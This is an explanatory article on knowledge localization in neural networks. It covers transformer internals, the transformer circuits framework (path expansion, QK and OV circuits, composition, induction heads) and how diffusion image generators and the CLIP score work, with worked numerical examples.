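# Knowledge localization in transformer language models and its extension to diffusion image generators

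## How transformers and diffusion image generators work

A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" normally continues with "Paris". An image generator given "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" produces an airplane in something like Van Gogh's brushwork. Both networks consist of millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually, and no one enters the fact or the style by hand. Knowledge localization is the attempt to find which parts of a network are responsible for outputs like these.

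The reasons for localizing knowledge are mostly practical. An auditor could check what a model has learned, and an engineer could correct one outdated fact without retraining the whole network. With image generators, the aim is often to remove knowledge. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues) and *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) both give copyrighted material as a leading example.

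Researchers developed most of the methods on language models and began carrying them over to image generators in 2023.

### From a prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation for GPT-like models, the kind relevant here.

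The model first looks up each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. The token's row, called its embedding, contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one.

After the embedding step, every token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) defines it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it rather than replacing it, though a layer can cancel earlier information by adding its negative. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and GPT-3 has 96 such pairs.

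An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ at each position $j$ up to and including $i$. It turns the comparisons into weights:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax converts a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each position, computes the weighted sum of these values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. The transformer circuits framework divides the head into two separable parts, the QK circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the OV circuit, which determines what it writes.

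Attention is the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, which starts as the embedding of "in" and contains no information about the tower. An attention head, or a chain of heads, must move the relevant information there. The architecture does not determine whether the model connects the tower to "Paris" at the tower's position, before the information moves, or at the last position, afterward.

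An MLP layer treats each position on its own. It multiplies the vector $x$ by a matrix into a wider space, typically four times as wide, applies a simple nonlinear function $g$ to each number there, and multiplies back down:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Each number that comes out of $g$ is the activation of one neuron. A neuron activates to the extent that the residual stream matches its column of $W_{\text{in}}$. It adds its row of $W_{\text{out}}$, scaled by that activation, to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions.

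Before each of these layers reads the stream, the model also rescales the vector to a standard size, a step called layer normalization. Analysts can fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" has a higher logit than "Rome" or "the". The final vector is a sum, and matrix multiplication distributes over sums. So, with the normalization factor held fixed, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the starting embedding. Much of the work on language models uses this decomposition.

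### From noise to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time. It learns to do so from captioned images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. If $z_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same shape, the spoiled version at noise level $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

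where $\alpha_t$ falls from near one, an almost clean image, to near zero, almost pure noise. The network receives $z_t$, the level $t$ and an encoding $c$ of the caption. It has to predict the noise, and training minimizes the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$ over many images and noise levels.

In most current systems, $z_0$ is a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than the pixels themselves. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people barely perceive, and that a diffusion model working on pixels uses computation on it anyway. They therefore first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that compresses the image into a latent and a decoder that reconstructs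 the image from it. The diffusion model works only on the latents. For example, *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to turn a 128 by 128 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid with four numbers per cell, which reduces 49,152 numbers to 1,024. The grid keeps the image's layout, so a cell in its top left corner represents the top left of the image.

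A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into one vector per token. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions. This encoder is itself a transformer with 12 blocks, and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in GPT. Other generators use T5, a Google language model trained only on text. Some also use a pooled vector, which represents the whole prompt. A search for where a generator stores knowledge of Van Gogh therefore has to cover both the text encoder and the denoising network.

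Generation begins with a latent of pure noise. At each denoising step the network estimates the noise $\hat\epsilon$ in the current latent, which implies an estimate of the clean one:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Early on this estimate is poor, so the sampler, the procedure that turns the network's predictions into updates, moves the latent only part of the way towards it before the network makes a new estimate. Rombach and colleagues cite step counts from 25 to 1,000. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Every step uses the same weights, and only the latent and the noise level change, so a single layer runs many times to make one picture.

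Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow. The path between image and noise is a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network predicts the direction along it, $\epsilon - z_0$, instead of the noise. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), who introduced Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, explain that curved paths need many small steps, while a perfectly straight path would need only one. Real models fall short of this, but FLUX.1[schnell], the fast version of FLUX, can work with four steps.

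### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. An earlier remedy was to train a separate classifier on noisy images and push each step in the direction that made the classifier more confident of the wanted label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to do without the classifier. During training they replaced the condition (for a text model, the caption) with an empty one at random, with some fixed probability, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each denoising step the network then runs twice, and the sampler uses a combination of the two estimates:

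$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

The first term is the estimate with the prompt, the second is the estimate without it, and $w$ is the guidance strength. At $w=0$ the formula returns the ordinary prompted estimate. Larger values of $w$ exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. For example, if one entry of the noise estimate is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, the guided value at $w=4$ is 1.3, well above both estimates.

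Bayes' rule motivates the formula. The probability that an image $z$ belongs to prompt $c$ is proportional to $p(z \mid c)/p(z)$, so a model that can estimate both densities contains an implicit classifier. The difference between the two noise estimates acts as that classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans call this only an inspiration, since a real network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function. *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, offers a reason why the method still beats an explicit classifier in practice: a classifier can get the label right from a small part of the image, whereas a conditional generator has to account for all of it.

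Stronger guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but also resemble one another more. Many papers and programs, including *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same formula with a guidance scale $s = 1 + w$, so no guidance ($w = 0$) corresponds to $s = 1$.

### Three designs

Diffusion image generators can differ in the internal structure of the denoising network and in how they feed text into it. Most of the evidence on localization in these generators comes from three designs.

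The oldest is the UNet with cross-attention. A UNet is a convolutional network, one that computes each point from its near neighbours. It shrinks the latent in stages, processes it at the coarsest scale and enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail straight across from the shrinking side to the enlarging side. Rombach and colleagues inserted cross-attention layers for the text. In these, the queries come from the image positions, and the keys and values come from the text tokens:

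$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the UNet's current representation of the image and $\tau(y)$ is the output of the text encoder for prompt $y$. Each image position thus receives a weighted mixture of information from the prompt's words. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the cross-attention layers are at three resolution levels. They all use the same text vectors, which the UNet never changes. Basu and colleagues count 70 layers in Stable Diffusion's UNet, a mix of cross-attention, self-attention (in which image positions attend to one another) and convolutional residual layers. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) keeps this design but makes the UNet three times larger and adds a second text encoder. DeepFloyd is also a UNet with cross-attention, but it uses T5 as its text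 encoder and denoises pixels directly.

The diffusion transformer, or DiT, drops the convolutions. It cuts the latent into small patches, treats each patch as a token and runs the sequence through transformer blocks, with a residual stream at every patch. Unlike in GPT, any patch can attend to any other. The original DiT took only a class label, such as "malamute". PixArt-α, which Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) built to reduce training costs, handles sentences by adding a cross-attention layer after the self-attention in each block. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) gives the formulas, in which the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from a fixed text embedding, as in the UNet. SANA follows the same design but replaces PixArt-α's T5 encoder with a small language model.

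Esser and colleagues considered a fixed text representation "not ideal", so each block of their model updates the text tokens as well as the image patches. The model is a DiT with joint attention, which they call MM-DiT. Its attention operation treats text tokens and image patches as one long sequence, so information flows from image to text as well as from text to image. Outside attention, the two kinds of token have separate weights because text and image embeddings are quite different.

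FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a variation on this design. The company published no technical documentation, so Greenberg (2025) worked out the model's structure from its source code in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports 19 of the double-stream blocks just described, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens share one set of weights. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the autoencoder produces a 64 by 64 latent, which the model groups into two-by-two patches, giving 1,024 image tokens alongside 512 text positions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream.

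FLUX receives the prompt both as tokens from T5 and as a pooled vector from CLIP. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how the pooled vector sets the normalization and the gates inside the blocks. The gates are multipliers that determine how much of a layer's output reaches the residual stream. Stable Diffusion 3 does much the same. Esser and colleagues regard the pooled vector as a coarse summary that cannot replace the tokens, but an experimenter who changes only the tokens still leaves some of the original prompt in place.

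| Design | Models | Where text enters | Are text tokens updated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet with cross-attention | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL, DeepFloyd | Cross-attention layers at several resolutions | No |
| DiT with cross-attention | PixArt-α, SANA | A cross-attention layer in each block | No |
| DiT with joint attention | FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | As tokens in the same attention as the image patches, plus a pooled vector that sets scales and gates | Yes |

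More recent image generators include Qwen-Image, which takes its text embeddings from a vision-language model (*DiTailed*, 2026), and unified systems such as BAGEL, which combine image generation with language modelling (*Lens*, 2026).

### The CLIP score

An experimenter who disables a layer in a language model can measure the effect as a change in the logit of "Paris". An image has no equivalent number, so a person or an automatic metric has to assess whether it still looks like a Van Gogh. The common automatic metric is the CLIP score, which Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, originally designed to grade machine-written captions for existing photographs.

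CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which returns a single vector. Its training, on 400 million image and caption pairs from the web, pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. For an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $c$ the score is

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative value and rarely saw one much above 0.4. The factor of 2.5 stretches that observed range to roughly zero to one. Some papers omit this factor, so CLIP scores from different papers are not always comparable. For example, Esser and colleagues report scores between 0.20 and 0.26 for their image generators, which appear to be unscaled cosines.

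The score's reliability depends on what it is used to measure. Localization experiments usually check whether an image contains one particular thing, and Hessel and colleagues tested the score on a similar task. They used FOIL, an existing dataset in which Shekhar and colleagues had altered correct captions by swapping a single noun phrase for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher than the altered one 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That is accurate enough for averages over many images, but the score could easily be wrong about a single image.

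## The transformer circuits framework

The logit for "Paris" is a sum with one term per component, but the size of a head's term does not explain how the head produced it. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to work this out from the weights. They studied language models with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers, typically with 12 heads per layer. Such models predict text poorly, but one can write their whole computation as a sum of routes, each running from an input token to an output logit.

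The equations leave out biases (constants that layers add) and layer normalization. Both fold into the neighbouring weights, except for a scale factor in the normalization that varies with the input. This factor makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths that pass through different layers.

### Heads as a sum

Most code for an attention layer does not look like a sum. Each head $h$ produces a result vector $r^h$ at a given position, the code stacks these vectors into one long column, and one large output matrix multiplies the stack. Cutting that matrix into blocks, one per head, gives

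$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

Programmers prefer the stacked form because one big multiplication runs faster, but the two forms give the same result. Each head therefore adds its own vector to the residual stream, so ablating a single head is a well-defined experiment.

Now take one head, with the residual stream at position $j$ written as a column vector $x_j$ and the attention weights collected in a matrix $A$. Its values are $v_j = W_V x_j$, their weighted sum is $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and its output is $W_O r_i$. Substituting each step into the next gives

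$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$ mix positions and leave the inside of each vector alone. The matrix $W_O W_V$ does the reverse: it changes each vector, in the same way at every position, and mixes nothing across positions. Elhage and colleagues express this with a tensor product. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, define $A \otimes W$ as the large matrix whose block in row $i$ and column $j$ is $A_{ij}W$. If $x$ stands for all the position vectors stacked in one column, and $\mathrm{Id}$ for the identity matrix, the head's three steps are

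$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\, x$$

Tensor products obey the rule $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$, so the three factors collapse into one:

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\, x$$

The attention weights are computed from scores, and the score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$ before scaling. So the four weight matrices of a head act only in two pairs, $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$, which is the core of the QK circuit, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which is the core of the OV circuit.

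Queries, keys and values are therefore just intermediate results. One could double every entry of $W_V$ and halve every entry of $W_O$ without changing the model's output. Nanda points out more generally, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, that one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors, so there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a value vector to mean anything.

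Both products are large matrices of low rank. In a model with 12 heads of dimension 64, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and $W_{OV}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Each head can therefore read from and write to subspaces of at most 64 dimensions each. Two heads can easily use subspaces that do not overlap.

### Path expansion

With no layers at all, a model looks up the embedding of the current token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix:

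$$T = W_U W_E$$

A transformer with no layers only multiplies each token's embedding by the unembedding matrix, so it can't use earlier tokens. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices also appears in the equation for every larger transformer, as the direct path from embedding to output. There it tends to cover what the other components don't, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

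A model with one attention layer is a product of three factors, for the embedding, the layer and the unembedding:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path through the model. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, one for the direct path and one for the path through each head.

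The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which full attention to one token would raise or lower the logit of another. A second matrix of the same shape, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between any two tokens. In principle, these two matrices describe the head completely, apart from its use of position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

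The softmax that produces $A^h$ is the only nonlinear step left. To remove it, the experimenter runs the model on a text, records every attention pattern, and runs the model again with the patterns held at their recorded values. In the second run $A^h$ is constant, so every term in the sum is a fixed matrix applied to the tokens, and the logits are a linear function of the tokens' one-hot vectors. Each earlier token's contribution to a logit is then an exact number, and the contributions add up with no interaction left to divide among them. Freezing the patterns doesn't explain why the head attended where it did, which requires a separate analysis of the QK circuit.

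### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "tick" and "tock", and a model with one head and a two-dimensional residual stream. The embeddings are $(1,0)$ for "tick" and $(0,1)$ for "tock". The other matrices are

$$W_U = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1.1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

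The first row of $W_U$ gives the logit for "tick" and the second row gives the logit for "tock". The prompt is "tick tock", and the model has to predict what comes next.

On the direct path, the vector at the last position is $(0,1)$, and $W_U$ turns it into logits of 1 for "tick" and 0 for "tock". This is the bigram rule that "tick" follows "tock".

For the head's path, the attention scores come first. The score from "tock" to "tick" is 1.1 and the score from "tock" to itself is 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The OV matrix maps "tick" to $(0,2)$ and "tock" to $(2,0)$, so the head writes

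$$0.75\,(0,2) + 0.25\,(2,0) = (0.5,\ 1.5)$$

$W_U$ turns this into 1.5 for "tick" and 0.5 for "tock".

| Path | Logit for "tick" | Logit for "tock" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Through the head | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Running the model in the ordinary order gives the same answer. The residual stream after the head is $(0,1) + (0.5, 1.5) = (0.5, 2.5)$, and $W_U$ maps it to logits of 2.5 and 0.5. Softmax then gives "tick" a probability of about 88 percent. The sum over paths also shows how much each path contributed, which the final vector alone does not.

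### Skip-trigrams and copying

In a real one-layer model, each head's path links three tokens. The current token $B$ attends to an earlier token $A$, which changes the probability that $C$ comes next. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can lie between $A$ and $B$. They found skip-trigrams by searching the two tables for large entries. In one example, an earlier "Israel" followed by a "K" raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Other examples show that the models had learned rules of LaTeX and HTML.

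Most heads mainly copied. Attention to a token raised that token's logit, and the QK circuit restricted the copying to places where the token was a plausible continuation. One kind of copying resulted from how text is split into tokens. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from a lone "R" back to " Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

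To count copying heads without reading billions of entries, the team used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector that $M$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale factor. If $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. *Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* writes a summary score of this kind as

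$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and near 0 for a random matrix. The head in the "tick tock" example has eigenvalues 2 and 2, so it scores 1. A head that made each token raise the other one by 2 would have eigenvalues 2 and −2, and would score 0.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspection of the weights by hand agreed. Elhage and colleagues treat the test as strong evidence and stop short of calling it proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some token less likely to repeat. For instance,

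$$\begin{bmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the −1 on its diagonal means that the second token lowers its own logit.

*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* checks the two circuits more cleanly by using a task with a known answer. It trains one-head, one-layer models to read between two and six integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. If the framework is right, the QK circuit should give larger numbers higher scores, and the OV circuit should copy the number the head attends to. The OV table had the bright diagonal expected from copying. The QK table at first looked like noise because it left out the position encodings, which indicate where each token stands in the input. With those added, larger numbers got higher scores throughout. The tables can therefore be quite readable, but leaving out position can make an orderly head look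 as if it has no structure.

### Where skip-trigrams go wrong

The split between the two circuits predicts a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head boosts both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The earlier token is "keep" in both cases, so the OV circuit writes the same thing, a boost to "mind" and to "bay". The current token, "in" or "at", affects only how much attention "keep" gets. The head must therefore also boost "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In effect, the head represents a function of the earlier token $a$, the current token $b$ and the predicted token $c$ as $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, and no choice of factors can make $c$ depend on $b$.

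Elhage and colleagues frequently found such bugs in the weights of their one-layer models. They did not measure how much the bugs reduced prediction accuracy, and they suspected that the tradeoff benefited the model overall. The finding is still one of the better arguments for the framework, because it shows that an odd error can be derived from the structure of a head without watching the model fail.

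Nanda notes that a model can avoid the error by giving each phrase its own head. This works only while heads outnumber the phrases that share a source token. When they don't, according to *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, the model cannot give each skip-trigram its own head and may spread them over several heads instead.

The skip-trigram description also has a problem, because attention weights sum to one and a token that attracts more attention takes it away from the others. Elhage and colleagues mention this in a footnote, but it matters more than a footnote suggests. Suppose that a model must label the reviews "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad" as positive or negative. If each word contributed independently to the label, the contributions for "very good" and "not bad" would have to total more than zero, and those for "very bad" and "not good" less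 than zero. Both totals consist of the same four numbers, so this is impossible.

Two heads in a single layer can nonetheless do it. When "not" is present, the first head attends almost entirely to it and writes nothing from it. Otherwise, the head attends to the adjective and writes the adjective's ordinary label. The second head does the same with "very" in place of "not", except that it writes the opposite label. The important entry in each head's QK table belongs to a word from which the head writes nothing, so a reader who went through the tables one skip-trigram at a time would probably miss it.

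Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They see no algorithmic mystery left in it, only far too many entries to keep in mind. Competition for attention somewhat weakens the claim that no mystery is left. The tables contain everything, but an entry's effect can depend on which other tokens are in the text.

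### Two layers and composition

A second layer makes composition possible, meaning that a later head can read what an earlier head wrote. Without composition, the second layer would only provide more skip-trigrams. Because the residual stream only passes vectors along, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives a direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

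Expanding the two-layer model gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) + \sum_{h_1, h_2} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)$$

where $h$ runs over all heads, $h_1$ over the first layer and $h_2$ over the second. With 12 heads in each layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a pair. Each pair behaves like a head in its own right, with attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, so the paper calls it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend one token back, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back.

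The expansion of the logits takes the attention patterns as given, but the second layer's patterns depend on the first layer. The stream at position $i$ after the first layer is $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{h_1} h_1(x)_i$, so the second-layer score from position $i$ to position $j$ is $\tilde{x}_i^T W_{QK}\, \tilde{x}_j$. This score also multiplies out into separate terms, some with a first-layer head on the query side, some with one on the key side, and some with both.

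A later head can therefore use an earlier head's output in three ways, which Nanda illustrates with the phrase "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In Q-composition, the output affects the later head's query, so the position of "in" can carry the information that a place name should come next. In K-composition, it affects the key, so the position of "Tower" can carry the information that it ends a proper noun, which makes later positions attend to it. In V-composition, it affects the value, so what the later head moves to "in" can include the fact that the tower is in Paris. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes only what it moves.

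To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Q-composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$, and V-composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ instead. The score lies between 0 and 1. *Formalizing composition* explains the score through singular vectors, which separate a matrix into directions it reads and directions it writes, each with a strength. The score is high if the second head strongly reads the directions that the first head strongly writes. Random matrices also score above zero, so the team subtracted the score expected by chance.

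The score's upper limit is misleading, though, because two matrices that match perfectly across 64 equally strong directions score only one eighth. The same post describes a correction by Nick Turner and Jack Strand, who divide by a tighter bound that depends on the two matrices' singular values, sorted by size, so that the perfect match scores 1.

### Induction heads

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, composition was used mainly to form what they called induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred. If "James Bond" appears early in a text and "James" appears again, an induction head raises the logit of "Bond". Bigram statistics help little here because many surnames follow "James".

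The circuit consists of two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Bond" to the token before it. It writes into the stream at "Bond" a vector that records "James" as the preceding token.
2. In the second layer, the query at the later "James" matches keys that record "James" as the preceding token. The key at "Bond" contains this record, so the later "James" attends to "Bond".
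3. The OV circuit of the second-layer head copies, so attention to "Bond" raises the logit of "Bond".

K-composition links the two heads, because the first head's output changes a key. Because the second head depends on this change, one layer is not enough. At the start of the computation, the position of "Bond" contains only that token and its place in the sequence, not which token came before. *Attention with Markov* reports a matching result for transformers trained on simple random chains, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism, but single-layer models could not.

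Nanda describes another way to build the circuit, using Q-composition instead of K-composition. A first-layer head attends from the later "James" to the earlier one and copies its position, and the second-layer head then uses that position plus one in its query. This requires position information in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only to queries and keys, so they could not form the circuit this way.

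The hardest test was a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowledge of ordinary English does not help on such input, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated. The weights also fit the explanation, since in all the induction heads both the OV matrix and the K-composition part of the QK circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, as copying and matching require. The team had picked these heads for their large K-composition, which risked circular reasoning, but a large composition score does not by itself make the eigenvalues positive.

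Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their composition diagram, which made part of the original evidence wrong. To save time, the code had rearranged a product of matrices in a way that preserves eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. The resulting measure happened to respond strongly to induction circuits and filter out most other composition. The basic mechanism holds after the correction, but the model is less tidy than the paper first claimed. The corrected diagram still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows other composition too. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

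Elhage and colleagues measured the effect of virtual attention heads in a separate experiment, running the model repeatedly with frozen attention patterns. In one run, they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, leaving only the direct path, and saved what each head would have written. In the next run, they inserted those saved outputs, which added all paths through one head but none through two. The remaining difference from the full model is the effect of the 144 pairs of heads, and it was small. Most of the benefit came from single heads in the second layer. Because the patterns were frozen, this result applies only to V-composition. It also comes from one small model, and they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where the number of virtual heads grows much faster than the number of ordinary heads.

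### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training, many of them with MLP layers. MLP layers make it much harder to derive a circuit from the weights, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

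The researchers wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. Most of this ability appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the induction heads formed in the same window. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability shifted to match.

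Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they could ablate heads and check the result. For large models they rate it as medium and correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

### Attention weights as evidence

The framework clarifies when a head's attention pattern shows which tokens mattered. If a head acts alone, its pattern and its OV circuit together give its exact effect on the logits. When heads compose, the pattern can leave out tokens that mattered. An induction head's pattern shows attention from "James" to "Bond" but not the previous-token head that made this possible. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change in each input would alter the output, can also miss this dependence. When a head attends to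 one token with near certainty, small changes to the key barely change the softmax output, so the token before "Bond" appears unimportant.

Raw attention weights can mislead even for a single head. They must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when it has no useful information to move, and many heads then attend to the first token of the text. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector at the source, $A_{ij}\lVert v_j \rVert$, a measure that Kobayashi and colleagues had also introduced. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and a value of length 0.1, and gives another token a weight of 0.1 and a value of length 5. The products are 0.09 and 0.5, so most of what the head moves comes from the other token, despite its smaller weight. Researchers on diffusion transformers use a similar quantity, the attention contribution,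 to look for concepts.

### A crowded residual stream

Value-weighting measures the size of the vector the head moves, but not what the vector represents. That is difficult to read directly from the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and it makes little sense to look for one that represents Paris.

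The stream also has limited capacity. Each MLP layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the remaining layers contain a similar number. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream must carry information in superposition, holding more separate signals than it has dimensions, with some overlap between them. They also saw hints that some components free up space. Some neurons write roughly the negative of what they read, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues, which would erase information already in the stream.

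This is a major reason the framework uses virtual weights to follow the connection from one component to another instead of decoding a crowded vector. For localization, it means that finding a fact in the residual stream at some layer does not show which component put it there or which later component will use it.

### MLP layers

The framework's biggest gap, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, is MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. For a stream of width $d$, the four attention matrices have $4d^2$ entries in total and the two MLP matrices have $8d^2$. Without accounting for MLP layers, one can probably understand well under a third of a model, since many attention heads read from them or write to them.

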